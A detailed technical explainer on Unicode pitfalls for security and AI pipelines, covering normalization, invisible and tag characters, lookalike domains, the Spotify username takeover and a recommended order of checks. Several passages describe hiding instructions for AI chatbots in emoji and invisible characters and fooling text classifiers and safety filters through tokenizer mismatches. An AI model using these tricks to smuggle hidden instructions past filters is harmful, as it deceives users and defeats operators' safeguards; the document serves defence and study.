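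A filter for tag characters doesn't cover other families of invisible characters. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) tested instructions hidden in an emoji. They worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's chatbot. FireTail sells protection against such attacks. It reported only whether each attack worked, so the results give little indication of how often such an attack would succeed.

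Unlike silent removal, Claude Opus 5's warning alerts the user that someone has hidden an instruction in the text. But this protection depends on the model detecting the instruction and not following it every time, while a filter removes the hidden characters whatever the instruction says.

### Variation sequences in Unicode 18.0

The proposal by Freytag and colleagues for Unicode 18.0 would make misplaced variation selectors visible, usually as empty boxes. A correctly placed selector may still have no effect, because the selector and the character before it, together called a variation sequence, must be on one of three lists maintained by the Consortium. One list is for emoji, one is for variants of Chinese characters, and the third is for other characters, such as mathematical symbols.

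If a sequence isn't on any list, software should draw the visible character normally and hide the selector, because a later version of Unicode might add that sequence. The Unicode Consortium planned to add 27 sequences in version 18.0 alone, for strokes used in Chinese characters and for mathematical symbols. Hiding the selector lets a program with older data display new text without filling it with boxes. But some selectors with no effect also stay invisible, so following this rule won't reveal every hidden message.

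Freytag and colleagues also wanted software to reveal other misplaced characters, including most cases of the same invisible character twice in a row and any tag character outside a valid emoji sequence. Under the proposed tag rule, the flag of England would look the same, but its tag characters would appear as a row of boxes if they followed an ordinary word. In its draft summary of the conformance changes, the Unicode Consortium mentions only variation selectors and variation sequences.

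## What do combining marks and normalization do to a string's length and meaning?

Combining marks are usually visible, but like invisible characters they can make a string much longer than it looks, because a single letter can carry many accents, even ten thousand. Normalization can also lengthen a string, to up to eighteen times its original length, and its stronger forms can change what the text means.

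### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

*Unicode Normalization Forms* (UAX #15, Unicode Consortium, 2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between strings. Canonically equivalent strings represent the same text and should always look and behave the same. The two encodings of é are one example. Another is the ohm sign (U+2126) and the Greek capital omega (U+03A9), which have separate code points only for compatibility with older standards.

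Compatibility equivalence is looser and connects characters that have the same basic identity but may look or behave differently, such as ² and 2, ① and 1, or the ligature ﬁ and the letters f and i. Whether the difference is only decorative can depend on the text.

The four normalization forms differ in which relation they use and in whether they leave accents separate.

| | Accents separate | Accents joined to letters where possible |
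|---|---|---|
| Canonical equivalence only | NFD | NFC |
| Compatibility equivalence too | NFKD | NFKC |

### Decompose, reorder, recompose

To normalize a string, software takes up to three steps.

1. **Decompose.** Replace each composite character with its parts, and repeat until nothing more comes apart. NFC and NFD use only canonical replacements. NFKC and NFKD also use compatibility replacements.
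2. **Reorder.** Sort each run of combining marks by combining class, a number that Unicode assigns to each mark. Marks of the same class keep their order.
3. **Recompose.** For NFC and NFKC only, replace a letter and its mark with a single character where Unicode allows it.

One example is Ḋ, a D with a dot above, followed by a separate dot below. Step 1 gives D, dot above, dot below. The dot below has class 220 and the dot above has class 230, so step 2 swaps them. Step 3 joins the D and the dot below into Ḍ, leaving the dot above as a separate character. Entering the dots in the opposite order gives the same string after normalization.

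Normalization keeps marks of the same class in order because their order is visible. The grave accent is closer to the letter in E + grave + macron than in E + macron + grave, so sorting the marks would turn one sequence into the other.

This table gives the results for seven inputs, with the number of code points in parentheses.

| Input | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é (U+00E9) | é (1) | e + acute (2) | é (1) | e + acute (2) |
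| ﬁ (U+FB01) | ﬁ (1) | ﬁ (1) | fi (2) | fi (2) |
| x² | x² (2) | x² (2) | x2 (2) | x2 (2) |
| ﷺ (U+FDFA) | ﷺ (1) | ﷺ (1) | Four Arabic words (18) | Four Arabic words (18) |
| Angstrom sign (U+212B) | Å (1) | A + ring (2) | Å (1) | A + ring (2) |
| Devanagari qa (U+0958) | ka + dot (2) | ka + dot (2) | ka + dot (2) | ka + dot (2) |
| ẛ (U+1E9B) | ẛ (1) | ſ + dot (2) | ṡ (1) | s + dot (2) |

Even NFC decomposes Devanagari qa, because the Unicode Consortium excludes it and some other characters from recomposition. The last character, an old form of s with a dot above, is one of only three in Unicode that have a different result in every normalization form, according to the Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ.

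NFC changes very little text. Like the other three forms, it leaves ASCII unchanged, and it also preserves the accented letters and symbols of Latin-1, an older Western European encoding. Mark Davis's *NFC FAQ* reports that about 99.98% of web page characters were definitely in NFC already, based on 700 million documents that Google examined in January 2009. The share differs between languages, and Davis notes that normalization matters more for Vietnamese and other languages of South and Southeast Asia.

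Even NFC can't be undone. It replaces the Greek question mark (U+037E), which looks like a semicolon, with the ASCII semicolon. A filter that checks for ASCII punctuation before normalization can therefore miss a character that appears only afterwards. NFC also merges some Han characters that older standards encoded twice, sometimes with small differences in shape.

Normalized text is much more stable than the skeletons used to detect lookalikes. If a string contains only characters that Unicode has already assigned, a normalized copy stays normalized in every later version. The Unicode Consortium warns, however, that programs with shortcuts based on older characters may incorrectly normalize some composite characters added in Unicode 16.0. These characters, in scripts such as Kirat Rai, change under NFC when they follow certain other characters.

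Joining two normalized strings can also produce one that isn't normalized. If one string ends in a and the next begins with a combining circumflex, the pair should become â. This can happen when an AI application inserts a user's message into a prompt template or receives a model's answer in pieces. The application needs to check the characters around each join, even if it has already normalized each piece.

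### How much a string can grow

The Unicode Consortium gives the worst cases in the current standard. They depend on the encoding as well as the form.

| Form | Growth in UTF-8 | Growth in UTF-16 or UTF-32 |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | 3 times | 3 times |
| NFD | 3 times | 4 times |
| NFKC and NFKD | 11 times | 18 times |

The figures of 11 and 18 both come from ﷺ (U+FDFA), a blessing that Muslims use after the name of Muhammad. Its compatibility decomposition spells out the blessing's four words in 15 letters and 3 spaces, or 18 code points. In UTF-8, the original character takes 3 bytes and the decomposition takes 33 (2 per letter and 1 per space), or 11 times as many.

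The Consortium guarantees that the limit of 3 for NFC will hold in all future versions. The figures for NFKC and NFKD are only the current maximums, so a character added later could exceed them.

#### A fixed buffer

Suppose a program reads up to 1,000 bytes of UTF-8 and reserves another 1,000 bytes for the normalized copy. An input of 333 copies of U+FDFA fits at 999 bytes, but NFKC expands it to 10,989 bytes. A C program that doesn't check the output size would write almost 10,000 bytes past the end of the buffer, which could crash the program or corrupt other data.

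A buffer of 11,000 bytes would be large enough for this input only if the program keeps the text in UTF-8. Many programs convert text to UTF-16 first. The 3 original bytes then become 18 two-byte units, or 36 bytes, which is 12 times the original size.

#### A limit checked too early

If a website limits display names to 100 code points and then applies NFKC, a name that passes the check could grow to 1,800 code points. A database that allows only 100 may then reject the name or cut it off.

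Checking the length before normalization can also reject a name that would fit afterward. The Vietnamese surname Nguyễn has six code points in NFC but eight in NFD, because ễ separates into e, a circumflex and a tilde. With a limit of seven code points, a user whose software sends NFD would get an error for a name that another user can enter. Checking the length after normalization solves both problems, but the website still needs a generous limit on the raw input to avoid processing huge strings.

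#### A token budget

A tokenizer that starts from bytes produces at most one token per byte, so the 999-byte input can't take more than 999 tokens. If the tokenizer applies NFKC first, the maximum rises to 10,989. The actual count would be lower because tokenizers join common sequences of Arabic letters, but a token budget based on the original length no longer guarantees that the text will fit.

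If the application drops the oldest part of a conversation when it runs out of space, a message that looks short could push out text the model needs. The application can avoid this by counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer, including any normalization the tokenizer applies.

### Letters with thousands of marks

Unicode sets no limit on how many combining marks can follow a letter. Display software usually places each additional accent farther above or below the letter, so a tall stack can run into other lines and make them unreadable. The marks also affect limits on length, memory use and processing time.

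The Unicode Consortium describes an extreme case in which a digit 2 is followed by 10,000 umlauts, one dot below and a digit 3. The 2 and its marks form one grapheme cluster of 10,002 code points, which takes 20,003 bytes in UTF-8. A limit of 280 grapheme clusters would therefore allow megabytes of text. Such a limit is fair to people who write with many marks, but the program also needs a limit in bytes or code points.

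To normalize this string, software has to move the dot-below mark to just after the 2. It can't output anything after the 2 until it has read all the marks, so it has to hold all 10,003 characters in memory. A program that reads text in small pieces may not have room for them.

Sorting can take even longer than reading. Davis's worst case is a letter followed by 999,999 marks in reverse order of combining class. According to the *NFC FAQ*, most implementations use a bubble sort, which swaps neighboring items until they are in order. This is quick for two or three marks, but the number of swaps grows roughly with the square of the length. For 999,999 marks it approaches 500 billion, which would take about eight minutes at a billion swaps per second. A sorting method suited to long lists needs only about 20 million comparisons. Davis suggests testing for long runs of marks and using another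 method for them, which adds little overhead.

#### Thirty marks, or four

The Stream-Safe Text Format in UAX #15 limits the work normalization requires without deleting anything. It allows at most 30 consecutive non-starters, the marks that normalization may reorder, counted in the text's NFKD form. Software converting text to this format inserts an invisible character, the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), wherever a run would exceed 30. Marks can't move past the joiner during normalization, so the program needs to sort only short groups.

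In the Consortium's example, the conversion inserts 333 joiners among the 10,001 marks. The dot below moves only to the front of its own group of 11 marks. The result is no longer canonically equivalent to the original, but the Consortium says the change doesn't disturb any meaningful content or affect ordinary text. For Davis's string, the limit reduces the number of swaps from nearly 500 billion to fewer than 15 million.

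The format keeps all the marks, so it doesn't help the reader. UTS #39's optional limit of four nonspacing marks is much stricter, and Hadley and Pournader also suggest forbidding any sequence that repeats the same mark.

Four marks per letter are enough for most modern writing. Vietnamese often uses two marks on one vowel, as in Việt, where ệ has a circumflex for the vowel's sound and a dot below for its tone. Hindi and Thai use combining marks for some vowels, and Thai also uses them for tones. Arabic and Hebrew can add marks for vowels, though everyday text usually omits most of them. In Biblical Hebrew, the letter shin can reach the limit, with a dot that determines its sound, another dot inside it, a vowel sign and a chanting mark. The rule is therefore reasonable for a username but could reject a quotation from scripture in which a letter has a fifth mark.

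The number of marks also depends on whether the program counts them before or after decomposing the text. The letter ế followed by three more marks has three marks in NFC but five in NFD, because NFD separates the letter's own two marks from the e. Counting in NFD gives the same number whether the original text was composed or decomposed.

Deleting all the marks would be simpler, but it would damage ordinary text. In Vietnamese, má means "mother" and ma means "ghost".

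### What NFKC leaves in place and what it destroys

NFKC turns many decorative characters into plain ones, but it doesn't fix lookalikes in general. Of the six tested earlier against the checks in UTS #39, it would fix only C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾, whose mathematical letters become ordinary Latin ones. It would leave the Cyrillic letters in "pаypаl" unchanged, for example.

The blogger paultendo examined about 1,400 entries in Unicode 16.0's confusables data in which one character resembles a single Latin letter or digit. NFKC converts 797 of these characters to plain letters or digits, but another check has to find the other 605.

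NFKC doesn't remove zero-width spaces, since they have no decomposition. A related operation, NFKC_Casefold, removes them and other default ignorable characters, along with case differences. It is intended for comparing identifiers. In ordinary text, it would delete the zero-width non-joiner that some Persian words need.

The distinctions that NFKC removes can change a number or a formula:

| Original | After NFKC | Change in meaning |
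|---|---|---|
| x² | x2 | "x squared" becomes a variable name or a product |
| 2⁵ | 25 | 32 becomes 25 |
| 1¼ | 11⁄4 | One and a quarter becomes eleven quarters |
| i⁹ and i₉ | i9 | A power and a numbered variable become the same |

The Unicode Consortium warns that developers "must not" blindly apply NFKC or NFKD to arbitrary text. It compares these normalization forms to lowercasing, which helps a program match words but isn't always an acceptable change to the text.

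Programming languages normalize names in code differently. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo reports that Rust uses NFC, partly because mathematicians may want π and its variant ϖ as separate variables. Python uses NFKC, which makes them the same variable. But Python normalizes only names written directly in code, not strings passed to `getattr()`, which looks up an attribute by name. Code that writes `item.ﬁle` with the ligature finds an attribute called `file`, while `getattr(item, "ﬁle")` looks for a name that still contains the ligature. A security check that uses one method may therefore get a different result from a program that uses the other.

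### A letter that looks like f and means s

NFKC and the confusables data can also map the same character to different letters. The long s, ſ (U+017F), appears in old books in words such as "Congreſs". The confusables data map it to f because it looks like one, while NFKC maps it to s because it is a form of s.

paultendo found 31 such disagreements: the long s, 16 styled versions of capital I, 7 styled zeros and 7 styled ones. For example, the confusables data map a bold mathematical 1 to the letter l, while NFKC turns it into the digit 1. The count covers only characters that one of the mappings turns into a Latin letter or digit, and it also comes from Unicode 16.0, so version 18.0 may give a different total. The removal of unused lines in version 18.0 shouldn't have reduced it. Those lines were for characters that NFD splits or replaces, and NFD leaves all 31 of these unchanged.

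The 31 disagreements are a smaller problem than they sound. paultendo's first post called the mappings wrong for systems that normalize text, but the later post corrects this. The skeleton test uses NFD, not NFKC, and the mappings are right for a test of appearance. Most of the disagreements also disappear if a program applies NFKC and then computes a skeleton. The bold 1 becomes an ordinary 1, which the confusables data also map to l. The same happens with the styled zeros and the styled capital I's, unless the program converts the I's to lowercase before computing the skeleton, because I looks like l but i doesn't.

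The long s (ſ) is the exception. Suppose someone applies for the username "ſteve" on a website that already has a "steve". The skeleton of "ſteve" is "fteve", so comparing skeletons finds no match. If the website applies NFKC first, the new name becomes "steve" and matches exactly. The website needs both tests because two names can have the same meaning without looking alike. Every part of its system also has to use the same result.

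### The Spotify account takeover

Spotify learned how much this can matter when two users found a way to take over other people's accounts. *Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking*, a June 2013 post on the company's engineering blog, describes the incident, which had happened some years earlier. When one of the users reported the problem on Spotify's support forum, the forum's manager challenged the user to prove it. Within minutes, the manager's account had a new playlist and a new password.

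Spotify allowed usernames in many scripts and converted each one to a standard form to prevent duplicates. The conversion used nodeprep, a procedure from the chat protocol XMPP that combines lowercase conversion with NFKC. Different parts of the system applied it again to names that were already converted. This would have been harmless if a second pass never changed the result, a property called idempotence.

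For some names, running Nodeprep a second time did change the result. Spotify's example uses an existing account called "bigbird" and a new one called "ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ", written in small raised capitals. Nodeprep lowercases text before it applies NFKC. The raised capitals had no lowercase mapping, so the first step left them unchanged, and NFKC then turned them into ordinary capitals. They became lowercase, matching "bigbird", only on the second pass.

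| Stage | Passes | Resulting name | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | One | BIGBIRD | The name appears to be free, so Spotify creates the account |
| Request for a new password | One | BIGBIRD | The link goes to the new account's email address |
| Use of the link | Two | bigbird | The new password applies to the existing account |

NFKC itself didn't cause the problem. All four normalization forms are idempotent, meaning that applying one a second time changes nothing. There were rare exceptions between Unicode 3.0 and 4.0.1, before the standard was corrected. But combining two idempotent operations doesn't always produce an idempotent one. Lowercasing is also idempotent, yet lowercasing a string and then applying NFKC can change it again when both steps are repeated.

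Nodeprep's designers had tried to prevent this with tables that gave the final result in one pass, but the tables covered only Unicode 3.2, which predates the raised capitals. Under Python 2.4, the software that Spotify used rejected characters outside version 3.2. A standard library change in Python 2.5 removed that protection without anyone noticing, so an ordinary upgrade introduced the vulnerability.

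Spotify stopped new registrations for a few hours, then accepted only names that the conversion left unchanged. Its permanent fix ran the conversion twice and rejected any name if the two results differed. The engineers found a handful of hijacked accounts, which were easy to identify because the attackers' accounts had incorrectly converted names.

The double check works for any conversion, even if the developer doesn't know why the conversion fails. UAX #15 also offers a protection specific to normalization, the Normalization Process for Stabilized Strings, which stops with an error if the text contains a character missing from the program's version of Unicode. Spotify's software did much the same before the Python upgrade.

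### Normalization inside tokenizers

Tokenizers that normalize their input don't all use the same form. Google's SentencePiece toolkit defaults to a variant of NFKC with additional rules for spaces and control characters, according to its documentation. A model's developer can choose another rule or turn normalization off, so knowing that a model uses SentencePiece isn't enough to predict how its input is normalized.

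Other tokenizers normalize text differently or not at all. Qwen-3's published configuration specifies NFC. Altıntaş and colleagues found in their comparison that GPT-4o's tokenizer doesn't normalize text. BERT is an older Google model that developers still adapt for classifying text. Its "uncased" versions convert text to lowercase, apply NFD and delete the accents.

| Tokenizer | Result for e + acute accent | Result for x² | Result for ﬁ |
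|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece, default rule | é | x2 | fi |
| Qwen-3 | é | x² | ﬁ |
| BERT, uncased | e | x² | ﬁ |
| GPT-4o | e + acute accent | x² | ﬁ |

A model that receives x2 may infer from context that the user meant x², but its input no longer shows which one the user typed. If the application logged the message before tokenization, a developer reading the log will still see x² and may blame the model for an algebra mistake that began in the tokenizer.

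BERT's method causes more damage in languages that use combining marks for vowels. The Hindi word कुल ("total") contains a vowel sign that Unicode puts in the same category as accents, so the method removes it and leaves कल, which means "yesterday" or "tomorrow". If a safety filter uses this tokenizer and the main model doesn't, the filter may classify a different sentence from the one the model answers.

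For an open model, a developer can find the normalization rule in the tokenizer's files. For a closed model whose provider reports token counts, the developer can send é in both forms and compare the counts. If the counts differ, the tokenizer doesn't convert both to the same form. Equal counts are weaker evidence that it does, because different token sequences can have the same length.

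## How often are people and filters fooled in practice?

User studies test whether people notice misleading text when asked to look for it. Experiments on classifiers measure how badly software can fail when a researcher searches for its weaknesses. Neither measures how often anyone tries these tricks on real targets. Researchers have to observe actual attacks to learn that, and they mostly learn about the ones that somebody caught.

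### Can people spot a lookalike address?

In *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition* (2019), Thao, Sawaya and colleagues asked 2,067 internet users in Japan to judge eighteen web addresses as safe or unsafe and to explain each answer. Eleven imitated well-known brands, and seven were genuine. Four of the imitations looked identical or nearly identical to the brand's real address. The other seven imitations had visible differences, such as the accent in expedîa.com or the missing letter in goole.co.jp.

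| Addresses | Judged safe | Judged unsafe | Judged unsafe for a valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four near-perfect imitations | 53% | 47% | Almost none |
| Seven visible imitations | 16% | 84% | 17% |
| Seven genuine addresses | 14% | 86% | Not applicable |

These are averages over the addresses in each group. Participants rejected the genuine addresses slightly more often (86%) than the visible fakes (84%). Most of the genuine addresses, such as google.com.vn and amazonaws.com, were less familiar than the brand's main address, and the researchers chose some of them because people might distrust them. Participants were suspicious of unfamiliar addresses, but this did little to help them tell real ones from fakes.

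More people may have recognized the visible fakes than the 17% who gave a valid reason. Thao and colleagues set aside vague answers such as "I have a feeling that", but people can sometimes recognize a fake without being able to explain how.

Nobody gave a valid reason for rejecting the three perfect copies, because they looked identical to the originals. Even so, 31% rejected the fake google.com and 63% rejected the fake paypal.com. Many of these people would presumably have rejected the real paypal.com too, but the survey didn't include it.

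People with more security knowledge did better on the visible fakes but not on the genuine addresses. This suggests their knowledge made them more suspicious rather than better at telling the two apart. A background in computer science made no clear difference.

The survey also told participants to think about safety, a reminder people don't get when they read a scam email. People who are busy with something else probably accept more of the visible fakes than the 16% accepted in this study.

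### What browsers change

A browser can make a lookalike domain name obvious by displaying it in Punycode, an ASCII encoding marked by the prefix "xn--". If someone replaces both a's in paypal.com with Cyrillic letters, the address bar shows xn--pypl-53dc.com. But Punycode also makes legitimate internationalized domain names (those containing non-ASCII characters) unreadable. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* says that using it too widely would hurt people around the world who don't read addresses in Latin letters. Browsers therefore have rules for deciding which names to convert.

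Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, tested these rules with more than 9,000 domain names. The tests covered five desktop and two mobile browsers, in versions released between January 2015 and April 2020. Every browser had gaps, and Chrome had relaxed its rules at one point and allowed some lookalikes again. In a user study, the names that got past the browsers were still highly deceptive.

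According to Punycoder, a website about these encodings, the study included 1,855 registered lookalike domains. Chrome displayed 64.1% of them in Punycode, Safari 9.7% and Firefox 6.1%. The same link could therefore look suspicious in one browser and normal in another. These figures are more than six years old, and the browsers' rules may have changed since.

Thao and colleagues point out that Punycode in the address bar also comes too late for someone who trusts a link in an email or document. And it doesn't help with lookalikes that use only ASCII, such as wlklpedia.org.

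### How often do attackers use lookalike domains?

Davis and Suignard warn in the 2010 draft of UTR #36 that the use of confusable characters in spoofing is "often overstated". They say that such characters account for a small proportion of phishing, and that most cases resemble "secure-wellsfargo.com", which has no unusual characters. They refer readers to an article by Stéphane Bortzmeyer, which Microsoft's 2009 blog post *The FUD of IDN and Homographs* summarizes as finding most of the fear about IDNs and phishing unfounded.

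In *Cutting through the Confusion* (2006), Holgers, Watson and Gribble recorded nine days of web traffic from a computer science department at the University of Washington. They found 237 registered lookalikes of the sites people had visited, but none of the 828 computers in the recording had visited one. Only 12% of the lookalikes used characters outside ASCII.

Holgers and colleagues also opened the lookalike sites they had found, including lookalikes of 500 popular websites. About 45% showed advertisements, and 1.3% copied the real site. The copies were parodies or warnings about lookalikes, and none tried to collect sensitive information.

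A count of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if those 828 computers had been typical of the whole web, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 280 every nine days, or millions of people worldwide. Attackers also had less reason to register IDNs at the time because Internet Explorer, the most widely used browser, didn't support them yet.

Reports of actual phishing are more convincing. Virus Bulletin's *Significant rise in Chinese phishing sites* (2011) cites a report by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, which found only two lookalike internationalized domain names (IDNs) in phishing attacks since January 2007. Virus Bulletin concludes that phishers care little about the domain names they use. UASG (2017) also called such attacks rare. The group promotes IDNs, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the earlier count.

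Later studies found many more registered lookalikes. Thao and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 1.4 million IDNs, 1,516 of which closely resembled one of the 1,000 most popular domains. *ShamFinder* (2019) adds that the survey found another 42,671 possible lookalikes that nobody had registered, so people had registered only about 3% of the possible lookalikes. The paper also mentions a separate search that found 2,984 lookalikes of 810 domains.

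Studies that focus on famous English names may miss other deceptive domain names. *DomainScouter* (Chiba, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 4.4 million registered IDNs under 570 endings such as .com. It found many deceptive names that earlier work had overlooked, including imitations of non-English brands and names that combined a lookalike character with another trick, such as an added word.

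A registered name may belong to an attacker, an advertiser or the brand itself, so these counts don't show that phishing with lookalikes has become common. UTR #36 was right that few phishing attacks used lookalikes at the time. An attacker rarely needs one if a name like "secure-wellsfargo.com" works well enough. But that doesn't mean people can defend themselves against the attacks that do use lookalikes, because a good one is almost impossible to detect by eye.

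### How badly can classifiers fail?

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, a paper whose own title contains 1,000 invisible characters, tested how eight language systems handle changes that a reader wouldn't notice. The work came before Trojan Source and used four kinds of change:

- invisible characters
- lookalike characters
- bidirectional controls
- deletion characters, such as the backspace, which can remove a neighboring character from the display but leave it in the stored text

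Five of the systems were open models, and three were commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's Azure translation service and Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. For each sentence, a program tried many altered versions, each with up to five changes, and kept the one that did the most damage.

| Task | System | Sentences | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's classifier | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
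| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | A Facebook model | 100 | The attacker's chosen answer in 80.0% of attempts |
| Finding names of people and places | A BERT model | 500 | The attacker's chosen label in 90.2% of attempts |
| Recognizing emotions | A DistilBERT model | 500 | The attacker's chosen label in 79.2% of attempts |

The second task has three possible answers, and the researchers tried to produce each one, including the correct one. Their baseline success rate would therefore have been about 33% without changing anything. In the third task, an attempt counted as a success if even one word received the chosen label.

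The toxicity score of one insulting sentence fell from 96.8% to 8.2% after the changes, although the sentence looked the same on screen. Translation also got worse in an open Facebook model and in the two commercial services. Altered sentences prepared for Google's service also worked against Microsoft's, and vice versa, so an attacker might not need access to the system under attack.

Search engines had a similar weakness. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same query with 250 invisible characters added returned none. The researchers reported the problem to Google before publishing.

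Invisible characters had no effect on three of the open models: IBM's classifier and the BERT and DistilBERT models. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers probably ignored those characters, or that the models had learned about them in training. Deletion characters are harder to use because most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker would usually have to send the stored text directly to the system.

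These results are close to the worst case because the researchers could query each system as often as they liked. An ordinary user who happens to mix two alphabets would cause failures far less often. But a determined attacker can also query a system repeatedly, and hiding a classifier's scores does little to protect it. In the second task, the success rate fell only from 80.0% to 79.6% when the researchers could see the answers but not the probabilities.

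These systems date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones may not fail in the same way. Boucher and colleagues attribute much of the damage to tokenizers that replaced unfamiliar text with an "unknown" marker, which byte-level tokenizers don't do. Similar changes to text can still mislead the classifiers that guard language models.

#### Reading the text from an image

The most general defense in *Bad Characters* is to draw the text as an image, read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), and give the result to the model. This also helps with lookalikes, because OCR tends to return the more common letter.

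Boucher and colleagues tested OCR as a defense on the altered sentences they had prepared for the Facebook translation model, 500 for each kind of change. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. It also lowered the quality score for unaltered text by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misread ordinary words.

The conditions were favorable to the OCR program because the researchers drew all the text in one font, had trained the program on that font, and used English sentences. The error rate could be higher for a service that handles many languages. Drawing and reading every message also takes computing time.

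Boucher and colleagues therefore suggest less demanding defenses against specific problems. A system can remove a standard set of invisible characters, replace rare lookalikes with common ones, put text in display order, and apply or flag deletion characters. They call compiling the list of lookalikes a "daunting task" because Unicode is so large. Removing invisible characters is easy in English but, as the Persian examples show, can change words in other languages.

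### A phishing campaign with tag characters

Attackers were splitting text with invisible characters before *Bad Characters* appeared. *Fall of Giants* (2021) reports that in late 2018 the security company Avanan discovered phishing emails that used zero-width characters inside links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. That year, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed similar characters found in extortion emails.

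Microsoft (2026) described a much larger case in September. Its researchers wrote a rule to find emails with tag characters, because such emails might contain hidden instructions for AI assistants. The first version also matched the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, so they excluded those. Most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as messages from security researchers testing the technique.

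On February 8, 2026, the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. February 8 was a Sunday, and the campaign's senders later sent almost no messages on Sundays, but the count had also been low on the working days before it. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%, and it dropped sharply again after May 15.

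The emails in the sample that Microsoft examined offered business loans and credit, and contained no instructions for AI. The senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". A recipient saw the normal word, but a filter that searched for the exact string would not find it. A classifier could also fail if its tokenizer split the word into "fun", a tag character and "ding" instead of keeping it as a familiar token.

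#### Did it work?

Microsoft says that defenses that didn't depend on detecting the tag characters caught over 99% of the messages. These included checks on the reputation of senders and links, checks on whether an email came from its stated sender, and machine-learning classifiers. Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of a message and read it with OCR, the method Boucher and colleagues had tested five years earlier.

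The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* says the campaign failed. Most of the campaign's attempts to get past Microsoft's filters did fail, but the evidence doesn't show much more than that. At the peak, 1% of the messages would have been nearly 24,000 in one day. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the remaining messages reached an inbox, how many people replied to them, or how other email providers did. It also doesn't give the detection rate for similar emails without tag characters, so the effect of the tag characters is unknown.

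Other parts of the campaign probably mattered more. Nearly all the emails went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with a good reputation, which made them harder to distinguish from ordinary advertising. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique on its own moderation system and messages with invisible characters got the same verdicts as those without. If so, tag characters can't explain how the emails got through that system.

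The sender addresses fit the remark in UTR #36. On the first day the campaign used 148 domains, with names such as guardiangrowthfunding.com and thebusinessloanexpress.com. The 20 busiest domains were built from 28 ordinary English words and contained no lookalike characters, although the senders knew enough about Unicode to hide a tag character in the word "funding".

The broader campaign also began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them. Recipients could not see the characters, so the characters did not help persuade anyone to apply for a loan and at most helped some of the offers arrive.

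Tag characters are so rare in normal email that they made the campaign easy for defenders to find. About 96% of the messages that matched the rule came from senders that fit the campaign's pattern. On a day without an attack, though, nearly all the matches would be harmless.

### Hidden code in software packages

When Boucher and Anderson searched public code for Trojan Source attacks in 2021, they found almost none. In October 2025, Koi Security reported malware called GlassWorm in extensions on Open VSX, a marketplace for code editor add-ons. The attackers used a different method from Trojan Source, writing part of the program in invisible characters called variation selectors, so a reviewer saw what looked like blank space. The malware stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency from developers, and its operators could use the stolen accounts to publish more infected software.

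Unicode mattered more here than in the phishing emails, because it hid the harmful code from anyone who opened the file. But visible code still has to convert the invisible characters back into a program and run it, and defenders can search for that code. Aikido Security, another security company, searched for it in March 2026 and found more than 150 affected repositories on GitHub.

Most people who install an extension never read its code, so the hidden characters deceived reviewers and scanning tools rather than the victims. The attackers could also manage without these characters, since a Mac version of GlassWorm that Koi Security described around the end of 2025 hid its code with ordinary encryption instead.

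## Where in an AI system should text be checked or changed, and in what order?

A filter protects a model only if it checks the same string that the model receives. Spotify's account takeovers happened because two parts of one system used different versions of a username. A filter in front of a language model can fail in the same way.

SEI's *Normalize strings before validating them*, a secure-coding rule for Java, describes a program that searches its input for the characters < and > to keep out HTML tags. The input contains the word "script" between two small angle brackets, U+FE64 and U+FE65. These are different code points from < and >, so the search finds nothing. The program then applies NFKC, which turns the small brackets into ordinary ones.

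| Order | String the filter checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then NFKC | `﹤script﹥` | The next program receives `<script>` |
| NFKC, then filter | `<script>` | The filter rejects the input |

Since 2006, MITRE's catalog of software weaknesses has included the mistake of checking input before converting it to its final form. *Incorrect Behavior Order*, the catalog entry, recommends converting first and never decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can create characters that weren't there during the check.

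The filter also has to use the right normalization form. OpenSSF's *Canonicalize Input Before Validating*, a similar rule for Python, shows that NFKC turns the "one dot leader" (U+2024) into an ordinary full stop, while NFC leaves it unchanged. If a filter checks NFC text and the model's tokenizer then applies NFKC, the text can change after the check, as in SEI's example, even though the developer normalized it first.

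### An order of operations

The following order avoids these failures.

```
raw   = receive at most MAX_BYTES from the source
save raw unchanged
text  = decode raw strictly, once; stop on any error
stop if text is longer than LIMIT
text  = normalize text to FORM
found = unexpected characters in text, by this source's rules
copy  = text without the characters in found, normalized again
text  = reject, remove, mark or pass each character in found
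stop if text is longer than LIMIT
stop if the filter blocks text or copy
send tokenize(text) to the model
```

1. **Keep the raw bytes.** Every later step can lose information that an investigator may need.
2. **Decode strictly.** A decoder that guesses at malformed bytes may guess differently from the next program. This step includes escape codes in formats such as JSON. Bray and Hoffman, in *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, a proposed internet standard, warn that valid JSON can contain code points that never represent useful text, and that some libraries accept them silently and produce invalid UTF-8.
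3. **Bound the length.** Normalizing a very long run of combining marks can take minutes, so the limit has to come first. It should cover runs of marks as well as total length.
4. **Normalize once.** FORM should be whatever the model's tokenizer applies. If the tokenizer applies nothing, NFC is the safer choice for prose because NFKC can change its meaning.
5. **Find unexpected characters.** Normalization can produce characters that weren't in the input, so an earlier search could miss them.
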